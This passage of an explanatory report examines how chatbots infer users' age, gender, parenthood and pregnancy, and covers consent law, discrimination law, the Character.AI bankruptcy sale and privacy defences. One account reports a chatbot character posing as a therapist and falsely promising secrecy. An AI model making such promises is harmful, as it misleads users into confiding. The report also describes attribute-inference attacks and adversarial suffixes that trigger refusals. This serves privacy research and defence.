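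OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views, clicks and purchases, but not users' chats, memories, names or email addresses. However, a click can still reveal something about the person who made it, because OpenAI allows advertisers to add tracking labels to their links, and these remain when a user clicks. A shop could use one label for an advert matched to conversations about travelling with a baby. If the runner clicked it and then gave an email address to buy a sunshade, the shop could record that this customer probably had a baby, without seeing the conversation.

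In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and adverts they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In its example, someone who chatted about hiking might later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation or politics to show adverts. Age, gender and family life were not on that list, so a conversation about a baby's sleep could influence the adverts a parent sees in a different app, even if they had never mentioned the baby there. Meta also lets many advertisers select people by age and gender, which users usually give in their profiles.

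A reviewer can test adverts in much the same way as answers. The reviewer would set up two groups of test accounts, use one group to discuss nursery places and the other to discuss gardening, and then ask the same neutral questions from both. If adverts for baby products appeared after 20% of questions in the first group and 10% in the second, about 200 questions per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The reviewer should spread the questions over several accounts, because one account's results may reflect a single advertiser's campaign. Repeating the test with ad personalisation turned off would show whether that setting stops the earlier conversation from affecting the adverts.

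## Checking consent and legal grounds

The runner told a chatbot about a car seat and a sore back to get a training plan, and so agreed to let software read the message. It is much less clear that they agreed to let it infer that they are a parent, save that inference or use it to choose an advert. A company can justify those steps with the user's consent, but the law often accepts other grounds, so the user may never have agreed to them.

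### What makes consent meaningful

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". People must also be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it. These conditions are a useful test outside Europe too, and they are hard to meet when personal traits are inferred from conversations.

People in a conversation can't see which facts they are handing over as easily as they can when filling in a form. A remark about a hook turn, for example, can reveal that they live in Melbourne. The company can't list every possible inference, because a general-purpose model can draw conclusions that nobody planned, but it can list the ones it intends to use. "We estimate whether you are under 18" is far more informative than "we use your content to improve your experience". Even a clear notice helps only those who read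 it, and in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), 56% of US adults said they often or always agree to privacy policies without reading them.

Consent is specific if people can accept one use and refuse another. A single memory switch may cover remembering a nut allergy, working out that someone is pregnant and tailoring unrelated answers to both. Claude's separate setting for sensitive topics and ChatGPT's separate control for personalised adverts come closer to specific consent. Neither lets users allow the chatbot to remember what they tell it while refusing to let it guess more about them.

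Consent is free only if refusing is a realistic option. An adult whom ChatGPT classes as a minor can refuse the identity check, but then has to stay in the teen version. When OpenAI began testing adverts, people on the free plan could turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The lower limit may leave little choice to someone who uses ChatGPT for work every day, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a training schedule for running.

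Withdrawing consent is difficult when the user has to delete a fact from several places, as in ChatGPT. Withdrawing it also can't undo advice the user has already followed, or remove a guess about them that they unknowingly carried into another company's chatbot.

In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, because a user who leaves it ticked may not have noticed it. A memory feature that is on by default has the same weakness. The runner's chats also mention Sam's night shifts, and Sam has had no chance to agree or refuse.

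### The argument from expectations

Defenders of inference argue that people expect a helpful assistant to remember what they say and adapt to it. Someone who writes that they are 12 weeks pregnant would be annoyed if the next meal plan included raw fish. They say a chatbot that asked permission before every inference would be unusable, and users would soon click "yes" without thinking. In their view, people who choose a personalised assistant have already consented to the ordinary inferences that make it useful.

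The argument works well when the chatbot uses a guess once, in the conversation that prompted it, to do what the user asked. It is weaker when the system saves the guess for a year, and weaker still when the system uses it to benefit someone else, such as an advertiser. A user who wants a meal plan that is safe in pregnancy may not want adverts for prams. The argument also depends on a claim about what users expect, which researchers can test.

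### What users expect and accept

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Even so, nearly half had discussed health with ChatGPT and more than a third their finances. Respondents rejected giving a chatbot access to their search history, emails or device in return for better service, even when the offer included premium features worth $200.

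The researchers then described situations in which someone shared chatbot data, varying seven details. Participants found sharing more acceptable when there were safeguards such as informed consent and anonymisation. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a significant difference. This counts against the argument from expectations, which assumes that people judge a use by its purpose. But 300 people may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and the questions were about sharing conversations, not drawing conclusions from them.

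Other evidence suggests that users can't foresee what a model will infer about them. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Wang, Peddinti and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a language model could infer from short pieces of text. The participants did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the text to prevent an inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. A user who keeps chatting after reading a privacy notice has therefore not necessarily accepted the inferences a model makes from the chat.

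People make finer distinctions about consent once they can see what a system has inferred about them. *"I Know Even If You Don't Tell Me"* (Asthana, Im and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 877 participants, who answered questions about themselves to get recommendations for public art. The system showed them what it had inferred, and they chose what it could use. They were less willing to allow the use of inferences that were sensitive or wrong, and of the answers that had led to them. The experiments came closer to testing consent to inference than a general survey would, although the system was not a chatbot and art recommendations matter less than medical advice.

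None of these studies measured how often users of a commercial chatbot would accept a particular guess, such as "probably a parent", if asked. A company could find out by showing its guesses to a random sample of users and recording how many they keep, correct or delete.

### When EU law applies to a guess

The GDPR applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A guess about a user can count as personal data even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. By the same reasoning, a note that a user is "probably a mother" would be personal data.

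The regulation also defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, interests or behaviour. Estimating someone's age from their questions to tailor an answer is probably profiling, though saving the statement "I'm 34" is not in itself. The company needs a legal ground for making such an estimate. Consent is one of six possible grounds, four of which are likely to matter for a consumer chatbot.

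| Legal ground | Where it fits best | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A feature the user turns on | A setting that was on when the user arrived |
| Contract | Remembering what the user asked the chatbot to remember | A guess the service could do without |
| Legitimate interests | Mild uses that people expect and can refuse | Sensitive or surprising guesses |
| Legal obligation | An age check that a law requires | Any use beyond that law's purpose |

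The contract ground covers only what is necessary to provide the service. In *Mousse* (2025), a French rail company made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket, so that it could address them accordingly. The Court found that the company didn't need a customer's presumed gender to sell rail travel and could use a neutral greeting. The same objection would apply to a chatbot that infers gender to choose its tone. Its provider might argue that some sentences in French or Portuguese need a gendered form, but the chatbot can often rephrase them or ask the user.

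To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful aim, use no more data than the aim requires, and show that users' rights do not outweigh that aim. The GDPR's introductory text makes users' reasonable expectations part of that assessment, so the surveys have some legal weight. In *Mousse*, the Court said that the company could not rely on this ground if it had not told customers what its interest was. The Court also said that customers' rights might prevail because of the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

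The Court reasoned similarly in *Meta Platforms* (2023), where it doubted that personalised content was necessary for a social network, even if users found it helpful. It also held that users must be able to refuse data uses that the contract doesn't require without losing the whole service. If necessary, the provider may charge them an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. Whether a chatbot with fewer free messages would count as "equivalent" is open to argument.

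### When an ordinary fact becomes a sensitive one

The GDPR's special categories of data include health, religion, ethnic origin, sex life and sexual orientation. They do not include age, gender or having children. But pregnancy is a health matter, and a few ordinary facts can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing data from which someone could deduce sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. They could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not special category data, but readers could deduce from it whether the person had a partner of the same sex.

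The same deduction is easy to make from a chat. If a user mentions "my husband" and the system infers that the user is a man, together these reveal his sexual orientation. If the user is actually a woman, the inference about orientation is false, but the data may still be protected. In *Meta Platforms* the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it treated customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the buyer might have ordered them for someone else. For the same reason, a question about which cheeses are safe in pregnancy could be health data even if the user is asking for a sister.

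A company that processes such data must qualify for an exception on a separate list, which does not include legitimate interests or an ordinary contract. For a consumer chatbot, the realistic exception is usually explicit consent, which is a serious obstacle to saving inferred pregnancies by default.

Companies reasonably complain that the ruling is too broad. A reader could deduce a health problem or a religion from nearly any long chat history, so the ruling, taken literally, would make almost all chatbot data special category data. The category would then no longer single out what is sensitive. The Court has not decided how the ruling applies to a general-purpose chatbot that could make such a deduction but doesn't. A reviewer can be more confident that the ruling covers a deduction the system writes into a note or uses to select an answer.

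### Seeing, correcting and refusing an inference

People can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. Opinions about a person are personal data, so the reply should include saved inferences and age estimates as well as chats. The separate right to take data to another service covers only data the person provided, so a user could move the statement "I'm 34" but not the company's guess about whether they are a parent.

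An access request can reveal inferences the company has stored about a user, which the planted-facts test could not. A reviewer who lives in the EU can file one for the test account and check whether the company's response includes an age category or advertising topics. It will not include a guess that existed only in the model's internal calculations while it was writing to the user, because the company did not store it.

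The right to correction is easier to apply to false statements than to predictions. If a record lists the runner as a woman and he is a man, the company has to fix it. If the record gives a 70% probability that he is a woman, the company could argue that the estimate was accurate on the evidence it had. The runner could reply, more persuasively, that the company now has better evidence. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about a refugee register in Hungary, the Court held that an authority had to correct a person's recorded gender if it was inaccurate and could not demand proof of surgery. By comparison, a chatbot company would struggle to justify keeping its guess after the user had corrected it.

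Users can also object to profiling that relies on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override the user's rights. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the company must always stop. Another provision restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Giving someone a slightly different running plan would not qualify, but closing an adult's account because software misclassified them as a child might.

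The European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. This would make little difference to a chatbot with named accounts, since the company can easily identify its users. The proposal would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, subject to an unconditional right to object, and would let them refuse access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection. An early leaked draft would have limited special protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, undoing much of C-184/20, but the Commission left that out. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they can change it first, so a reviewer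 should check the consolidated text of the GDPR for the date on which the company made the inference.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that data protection law does too little to control what companies infer about people, because it focuses on the input data and gives people only weak ways to challenge the resulting inferences. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

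Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

Suppose a bank's chatbot inferred from the car seat that the runner was a mother and therefore likely to take unpaid leave. The inference would fail the first test because mentioning a car seat is poor evidence of gender. It would fail the second because a lender should not treat motherhood as a sign of risk. The third test requires error rates for each group, and a system that misclassified nearly half of women as men, as Llama did, would fail it.

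The proposal's weakest point is the word "reasonable", because people disagree about which evidence is acceptable. An age-prediction team may see questions about middle school as obvious evidence, while a teacher may see them as an unfair basis for restricting an account. Courts define "reasonable" case by case in many other areas of law, but companies would face years of uncertainty before courts did so here.

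The proposal also assumes that a company decides to draw an inference and can justify it in advance. That fits a credit score better than a chatbot, which may make thousands of inferences while answering and never record them. The duty to justify inferences would be workable if it applied only to those that a company saves, shows to others or uses to restrict a user, but it would then not cover a guess that changes one answer without the user noticing.

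Companies would also object that a full justification could reveal trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss. Regulators could inspect the method in confidence, but users would then have to trust the regulator's judgment. The reliability test might also encourage surveillance. Llama guessed age better from whole histories than from short extracts, so a company could meet a higher standard by collecting more data. The first two tests are meant to prevent this, since it can be unacceptable for a company to infer that a user is pregnant even if the inference is highly accurate.

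A final objection is that existing law already provides most of the protection the proposal would. The rulings in *Meta Platforms*, *Lindenapotheke* and *Mousse* all came after the proposal and strengthened people's legal position. But none of them requires a company to show that an ordinary guess about age or parenthood is statistically reliable before using it, so the third test would still add to existing law.

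### California's rules on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. The Act applies to any business in California with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to some smaller ones, so it covers the major chatbot companies.

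In 2022 California's attorney general issued a formal opinion that people have a right to see inferences a business generated itself, if the business drew them from personal information and used them to create a profile. A business that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, has not created a profile. By that reasoning, the Act may not cover a guess that a chatbot uses for one reply and discards, but it does cover one the chatbot saves to memory. The business does not have to reveal how it made the guess. Courts give such opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

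Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, including a wrong inference. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers information the business collected "from the consumer", and a company could argue that it did not collect its own inferences from anyone. A reviewer should test whether the company keeps an inference such as "probably a parent" after deleting the chat, since keeping it would defeat the purpose of the request.

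Health, religion and sexual orientation count as sensitive under the Act, but age, gender and parenthood generally don't. People can limit how a business uses their sensitive information only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. A chatbot that uses a message about morning sickness only to suggest a remedy might therefore be exempt, but one that uses it to label the user as pregnant would not.

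An amendment in force since 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing or employment will have to notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

### Credit and housing

Privacy law mostly regulates how a company obtains and keeps information about a user, but discrimination law can forbid the company from using that information, even if it is correct and the user disclosed it willingly.

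The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of sex or marital status in any part of a credit transaction. It also covers age, with exceptions such as allowing a statistically sound scoring system to consider age if age does not count against applicants who are 62 or over. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also directly bans an inference about family plans. Lenders may not assume, or use group statistics to estimate, that a category of people will have children and lose income as a result. A lender could not lawfully reduce the runner's credit limit because a conversation with its chatbot suggested that the runner had a young child and another on the way.

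The Act also applies before anyone applies for credit, since a lender may not discourage people on a prohibited basis from applying. A bank's chatbot could break this rule without making any lending decision if it encouraged a married user to apply but advised a recently separated user with the same income and credit record to wait.

A general-purpose chatbot that explains how mortgages work is not a lender, but Regulation B's bans on discrimination and discouragement apply to it if it regularly refers people to lenders or selects lenders for them. They might also apply to a shopping assistant that matches users with credit cards. In November 2025 the federal agency responsible for the rule proposed removing liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects and narrowing the ban on discouragement, so a reviewer should check which version applies. Under either version, the Equal Credit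 Opportunity Act itself would still prohibit treating people differently because of an inferred marital status.

For housing, the relevant category is familial status. The Fair Housing Act protects households in which a child under 18 lives with a parent or guardian, as well as people who are pregnant or in the process of obtaining custody of a child. Landlords and agents may not refuse these households, offer them worse terms or advertise a preference against them, with exceptions such as qualifying housing for older people. The federal Act does not cover marital status, though many states protect it.

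A letting agent's chatbot would fall under the Act if it told a user with a toddler that a flat was no longer available, or steered the user away from an upstairs flat because of the child. Good intentions wouldn't excuse it. If the user asked for a ground-floor flat near a nursery, the chatbot could do as asked, because the user would have chosen the restriction rather than the chatbot inferring it.

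US law often shields websites from liability for what others post, so a service that only matches users with other people's listings may have a defence. But in a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that this protection did not apply when the site required users to state their sex and whether they had children, then filtered listings by their answers. The site eventually won because the same court ruled in 2012 that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a roommate. The 2008 reasoning still matters for a chatbot that writes its own recommendations, because that text does not come from a third party.

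A reviewer can apply the paired tests described earlier. Two test users would give the same income, credit record and housing needs, but only one would mention having a child. If the chatbot offered them different loans or flats, the company would have to explain why.

### Selling the chats of a bankrupt company

A company's bankruptcy severely tests the consent its users gave. Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It sought to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* put Character.AI's audience at about 12 million people a month, who spend around two hours a day on it.

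According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the planned sale covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included conclusions about users, such as the internal risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

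Even the officials involved found it unclear what users had agreed to. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes an objection from the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. The company's privacy policy allowed it to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of assets, which the Trustee called ambiguous because disclosing information is not plainly the same as selling it. The company had also updated the policy on 1 July 2026, apparently while looking for a buyer. Yet in the policy it told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

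*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot character posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". A character's reply is not company policy, but users who asked about privacy before confiding in it would have had little reason to read the policy, so their consent would have been misinformed.

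US bankruptcy law gives users some protection, but less if the company promised them less. If the company's privacy policy prohibits transferring personally identifiable information to outsiders when it files for bankruptcy, it can sell that information only in a way consistent with the policy, or after an independent privacy ombudsman has advised the court and the court has approved the sale. Character Technologies argued that its policy permitted the transfer and made an ombudsman unnecessary, though it was willing to accept one in appropriate circumstances. The judge at first only encouraged an appointment, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news digest. By 18 November, Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of user data, Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

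This law covers inferred facts poorly. Its definition of personally identifiable information includes details the customer provided, such as a name, address or email address. It includes other information about an identified person only if disclosing it would lead to someone contacting or identifying them. Disclosing a risk score or a guess that someone is a mother might lead to neither, although it could be among the most damaging information in the file.

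*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first contract to sell the app and its data, for $10 million, called for a court order allowing the data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The company's promises about privacy were to expire when the sale closed. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed the day before Character Technologies selected it as lead bidder. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), they were concerned that the buyer would have no obligation to honour requests to delete data or objections to its use. If users couldn't withdraw their consent from the new owner, that consent would fail the test of revocability.

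One argument for the transfer is that many users want to keep their characters and chat histories, which a shutdown could destroy. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer and said the information would move so that people could keep using their accounts. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence that excludes users' data. California's privacy law also does not treat a transfer in bankruptcy as a sale if the new owner takes over the business and uses the information consistently with the law. The new owner must notify users before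 making material changes that conflict with earlier promises. The attorneys general maintain that other state laws still forbid this deal.

The court could ask users for consent first. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the ombudsman recommended that customers opt in before their data moved, but the bankruptcy court let the sale proceed, according to Midpage, a legal research service. 23andMe had long disclosed in its policy that data might move in a sale, and the buyer agreed to keep and strengthen that policy. Requiring every Character.AI user to opt in would protect people who had forgotten their accounts, but might leave the buyer with too few users to keep the service going. A compromise would be to move active accounts after clear notice and a chance to delete them, and to erase dormant accounts unless their owners responded.

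After the states objected, the company announced that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer. It did not explain in the announcement how it will identify those accounts. If it uses the ages people gave at sign-up, the buyer will receive the chats of children who claimed to be adults. If it also uses its age-prediction model, adults wrongly classified as minors could lose their histories. The states had asked the court for broader protection, covering chats that people created as minors even if they are adults now, such as those a 19-year-old wrote at 15. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

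## Ways to limit the harm

Designers can first act to prevent harm before the chatbot infers anything about the user. After that, they have to deal with a fact or a guess that already exists, perhaps in several places.

### Not guessing

If a chatbot doesn't need a user's age or gender, its designers can leave out the step that extracts them. This prevents both wrong labels and correct ones that the user never offered.

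Using less personal information may reduce the quality of answers only slightly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, five models wrote personalised answers using only facts that human judges had agreed were relevant. The judges rated 54.6% of these answers no better than a generic one. People considered about 20% of a user's attributes relevant to a new question, while models chose 40% to 60%. The judges were rating answers meant for other people, who might have valued the personalisation more.

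Health advice that ignores the user's background can be dangerous. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 5,657 health conversations from real ChatGPT histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It rated each conversation twice, once without background and once with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that seemed safe without the profile seemed unsafe with it. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, where the share rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, to more than half in every country.

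Those ratings came from a model, which may be more likely to flag danger after reading a list of someone's illnesses. The profiles also consisted of facts users had disclosed, so the result is a good argument for using such facts but a weak one for inferring facts they haven't disclosed.

A rule against guessing is also hard to enforce. Designers can remove the gender field from a database, but the model may still represent gender internally and respond to it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) describes a way to reduce a model's reliance on such traits without inferring them for each user. According to the paper, methods for detecting signals of these traits could also help someone profile people.

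### Asking when the answer matters

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a six-week exercise plan and gives no personal details. Doctors generally advise pregnant women to avoid contact sports and activities with a high risk of falling. A 75-year-old who hasn't exercised for years should usually build up more slowly than a 25-year-old. The chatbot can guess these details without saying so, ask about them, or give advice that covers these cases.

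A hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 30 of them pregnant, illustrates the trade-off between guessing and asking. If the chatbot guesses without asking, it identifies half of the pregnant users and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If it asks, 80% of all users answer, all truthfully.

| | Guess silently | Ask one question | Cover both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant users who get suitable advice | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 | All 30, if they read it |
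| Other users who get a pregnancy plan | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| What the chatbot learns or assumes | 34 supposed pregnancies, 19 of them wrong | 800 answers | Nothing |
| Extra effort for users | None | One question | A few more lines to read |

Guessing requires the least effort from users but is the least safe option. Fifteen pregnant users get an ordinary plan with no sign that anything is missing. Past chats are a poor guide to pregnancy because people often ask about someone else. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 46% to 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's.

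Covering both cases doesn't require users to disclose anything, so it is a good default. But it becomes unwieldy when many conditions are relevant. Five conditions, such as pregnancy, older age, a heart condition, diabetes and a bad knee, can occur in 32 combinations. The chatbot could list five warnings instead of writing 32 plans, but users may skip a long list. A single plan gentle enough for everyone would do little for a fit 25-year-old.

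A question works best if it is about the plan rather than the person. A user can answer "Should I adapt this for pregnancy, a health condition or a long break from exercise?" with "yes, keep it low-impact" and not give the reason. This question is also more useful than asking about age, which is only a proxy for fitness, balance and health. The safest approach is to ask the question and also include a short warning in the plan, so that the six pregnant users who ignored the question would still have the warning.

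People seem willing to answer such questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that asks for details about a user's health question. In the first of four studies, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the largest, 130 people tried both the new chatbot and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the new one more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. Conversations with the new chatbot averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 3.7 for Gemini. The study measured satisfaction rather than safety, and the two chatbots had different screen layouts, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

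Where a chatbot places its questions also matters. In another of the studies, only 1 of 10 people directly answered the chatbot's questions, which came in the middle or at the end of long replies. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". Vague invitations are also easy to ignore. When asked for help with a workout plan, the ordinary Gemini ended its reply with "Let me know what you're aiming for". The new chatbot asked specific questions and got specific answers, such as "I enjoy walking".

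One question can still miss something important. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate health and financial advice from three chatbots. Advice that scored 5 out of 7 for an unspecified user scored 3 when the rating took into account that the user was highly vulnerable, for example, ill, in debt and isolated. The researchers then added up to five personal facts to each request, using either those that ordinary users said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap between the scores.

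### Using a fact once

After the user answers, the chatbot can adapt only the current plan and save nothing to memory. Otherwise, a saved note about a pregnancy could remain after the pregnancy ends, or appear when a colleague is looking at the screen.

If a chatbot doesn't keep what users tell it, they have to repeat it in each new conversation, and forgetting to do so can be dangerous. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the ulcer, operation or suicidal thoughts that made the advice unsafe. Without a record of the ulcer, a chatbot may suggest fasting a month later. The researchers propose health profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. Expiry suits temporary conditions such as pregnancy, but not lasting ones such as a nut allergy.

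"Not saved" can also be only partly true. Unless the user chose a temporary chat, the conversation history still contains their answer and the chatbot's reply, which might be headed "Your pregnancy-safe strength plan".

### Showing the guess and accepting corrections

If a system does keep a guess, it can check the evidence first and then show the guess to the user. *Re-Centering Humans* reports a test of such an evidence check. Human annotators doubted many of the attributes a model had extracted from conversations. The most common fault, in 54% of the doubtful cases, was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that someone "is learning French". The researchers trained a small classifier to flag poorly supported attributes and had the model revise or remove them. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

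An annotator can judge only whether the conversation supports a guess. The user knows whether the guess is true, which is the reason to display it, as the dashboard study did. But someone else may see the screen, checking a list of guesses takes effort, and correcting one can give the company more information than it had. A user who rejects the label "mother" should be able to delete it without supplying the right one.

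Corrections don't always last. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped topics can override a gender the user has stated. Even after six rounds on neutral topics, the stated gender remained Gemma 2's most likely option in only 69% of conversations. Steering can largely fix this, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers. A company could instead repeat the corrected fact at the start of every chat. That might create a new problem, because explicit statements of identity changed answers more than most other cues in the tests described earlier.

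### Why deletion leaves so much behind

Deleting a saved guess stops the system from reusing that entry, but the system can still make the same guess again from the remaining conversations, even if the user has removed every name and every statement about themselves.

The reason is that weak clues add up. For clues that are independent of one another, the calculation is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × …

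The strength of a clue is how many times more common it is in one group than in the other. Suppose a service has equal numbers of men and women, so the odds that a user is a woman start at 1 to 1. If a user's chat history covers five topics, each 1.5 times as common among women, the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% chance. Deleting the phrase "as a mother of two" from the history leaves all five topics in place. Deleting two of the topics as well still leaves odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Real topics overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but writing style supplies further clues.

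A model could still infer gender this way from the histories Zaman and Garimella had filtered. For the same reason, *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests anonymised text against a model instructed to use context and style as well as explicit identifiers.

Automatically masking identifying terms helps only a little. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results for a Microsoft tool that does this. After masking, GPT-4 still inferred 56% of personal attributes correctly on one set of synthetic comments and 62% on another.

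### Rewriting a message before sending it

A stronger defence is to reword the whole message. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that warns users what a chatbot might remember from a message and suggests a less personal version. In their example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers had GPT-4o write example rewrites, then used them to teach three open models the task, either by fine-tuning each model on about 87 examples from five users or by showing it ten examples in the prompt. They report that over 94% of the rewritten messages prevented attribution to the user. To get that figure, they had GPT-4o compare about 36 original messages with their rewrites and choose the version that attributed less to the user personally. It chose the rewrite in 94.4% of cases for the fine-tuned models and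 in all cases for the prompted ones. With so few messages, the true rate for the fine-tuned models could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

The comparison is also easy to pass, because a rewrite only has to be more private than the original and can still reveal a great deal. A question about quitting cannabis, for example, is still some evidence that the user smokes it. A harder test would be to send the rewrites to ChatGPT and count how many produced a memory about the user.

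Two of the researchers judged that the rewrites stayed useful in 87% of cases for fine-tuned models and 91% for prompted ones. Average similarity in meaning to the original was between 0.38 and 0.59, where 1 is identical. Some of this difference is intended, but some is lost content. One user listed their age, sex, symptoms and a high blood-sugar reading, and a fine-tuned model reduced this to a general question about how to determine whether the user could have diabetes. For the exercise plan, "What exercises are safe in pregnancy?" would be a good rewrite, but "Suggest an exercise plan" could be harmful because it leaves out the pregnancy.

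Yan and colleagues designed a two-part defence for text that people post in public. The first, TRACE, finds the words that a model pays most attention to when it infers an attribute, and has a model explain the inference step by step. A second model then rewrites the text to break that chain of reasoning, and the process repeats up to five times. The second, RPS, leaves the text unchanged and adds a string of characters at the end. It tries up to 10,000 random changes per stage to find a string that makes the attacking model begin its reply with a refusal.

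These are the shares of attributes that Llama-2-13B inferred correctly:

| | No defence | Rewriting (TRACE) | Added string (RPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% | 0% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% | 0% |

The zeros overstate the protection because an attacker can still guess when a model refuses to infer gender. A random guess would be right half the time, which is about as well as Llama did on the rewritten text. Yan and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that counts such guesses. By that score, the attacker's success rate against the added string was about 13% to 18% across all attributes.

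The string barely affects the text's meaning because the original words stay in place. Rewriting changes it more. A model that graded meaning, readability and invented content gave TRACE's text 87 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 81 when GPT-3.5 did. In one example, a "bloke in Montreal" who loved Bond films became "a person in a city" who loved "famous movies". The attacking model changed its guess from male to female, but a reader could no longer tell which films the writer meant.

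### Whether a defence works against another model

Rewriting works against many models because it removes the clues. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27% on one synthetic dataset and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24%. On a second dataset, both models still inferred about a third of attributes correctly.

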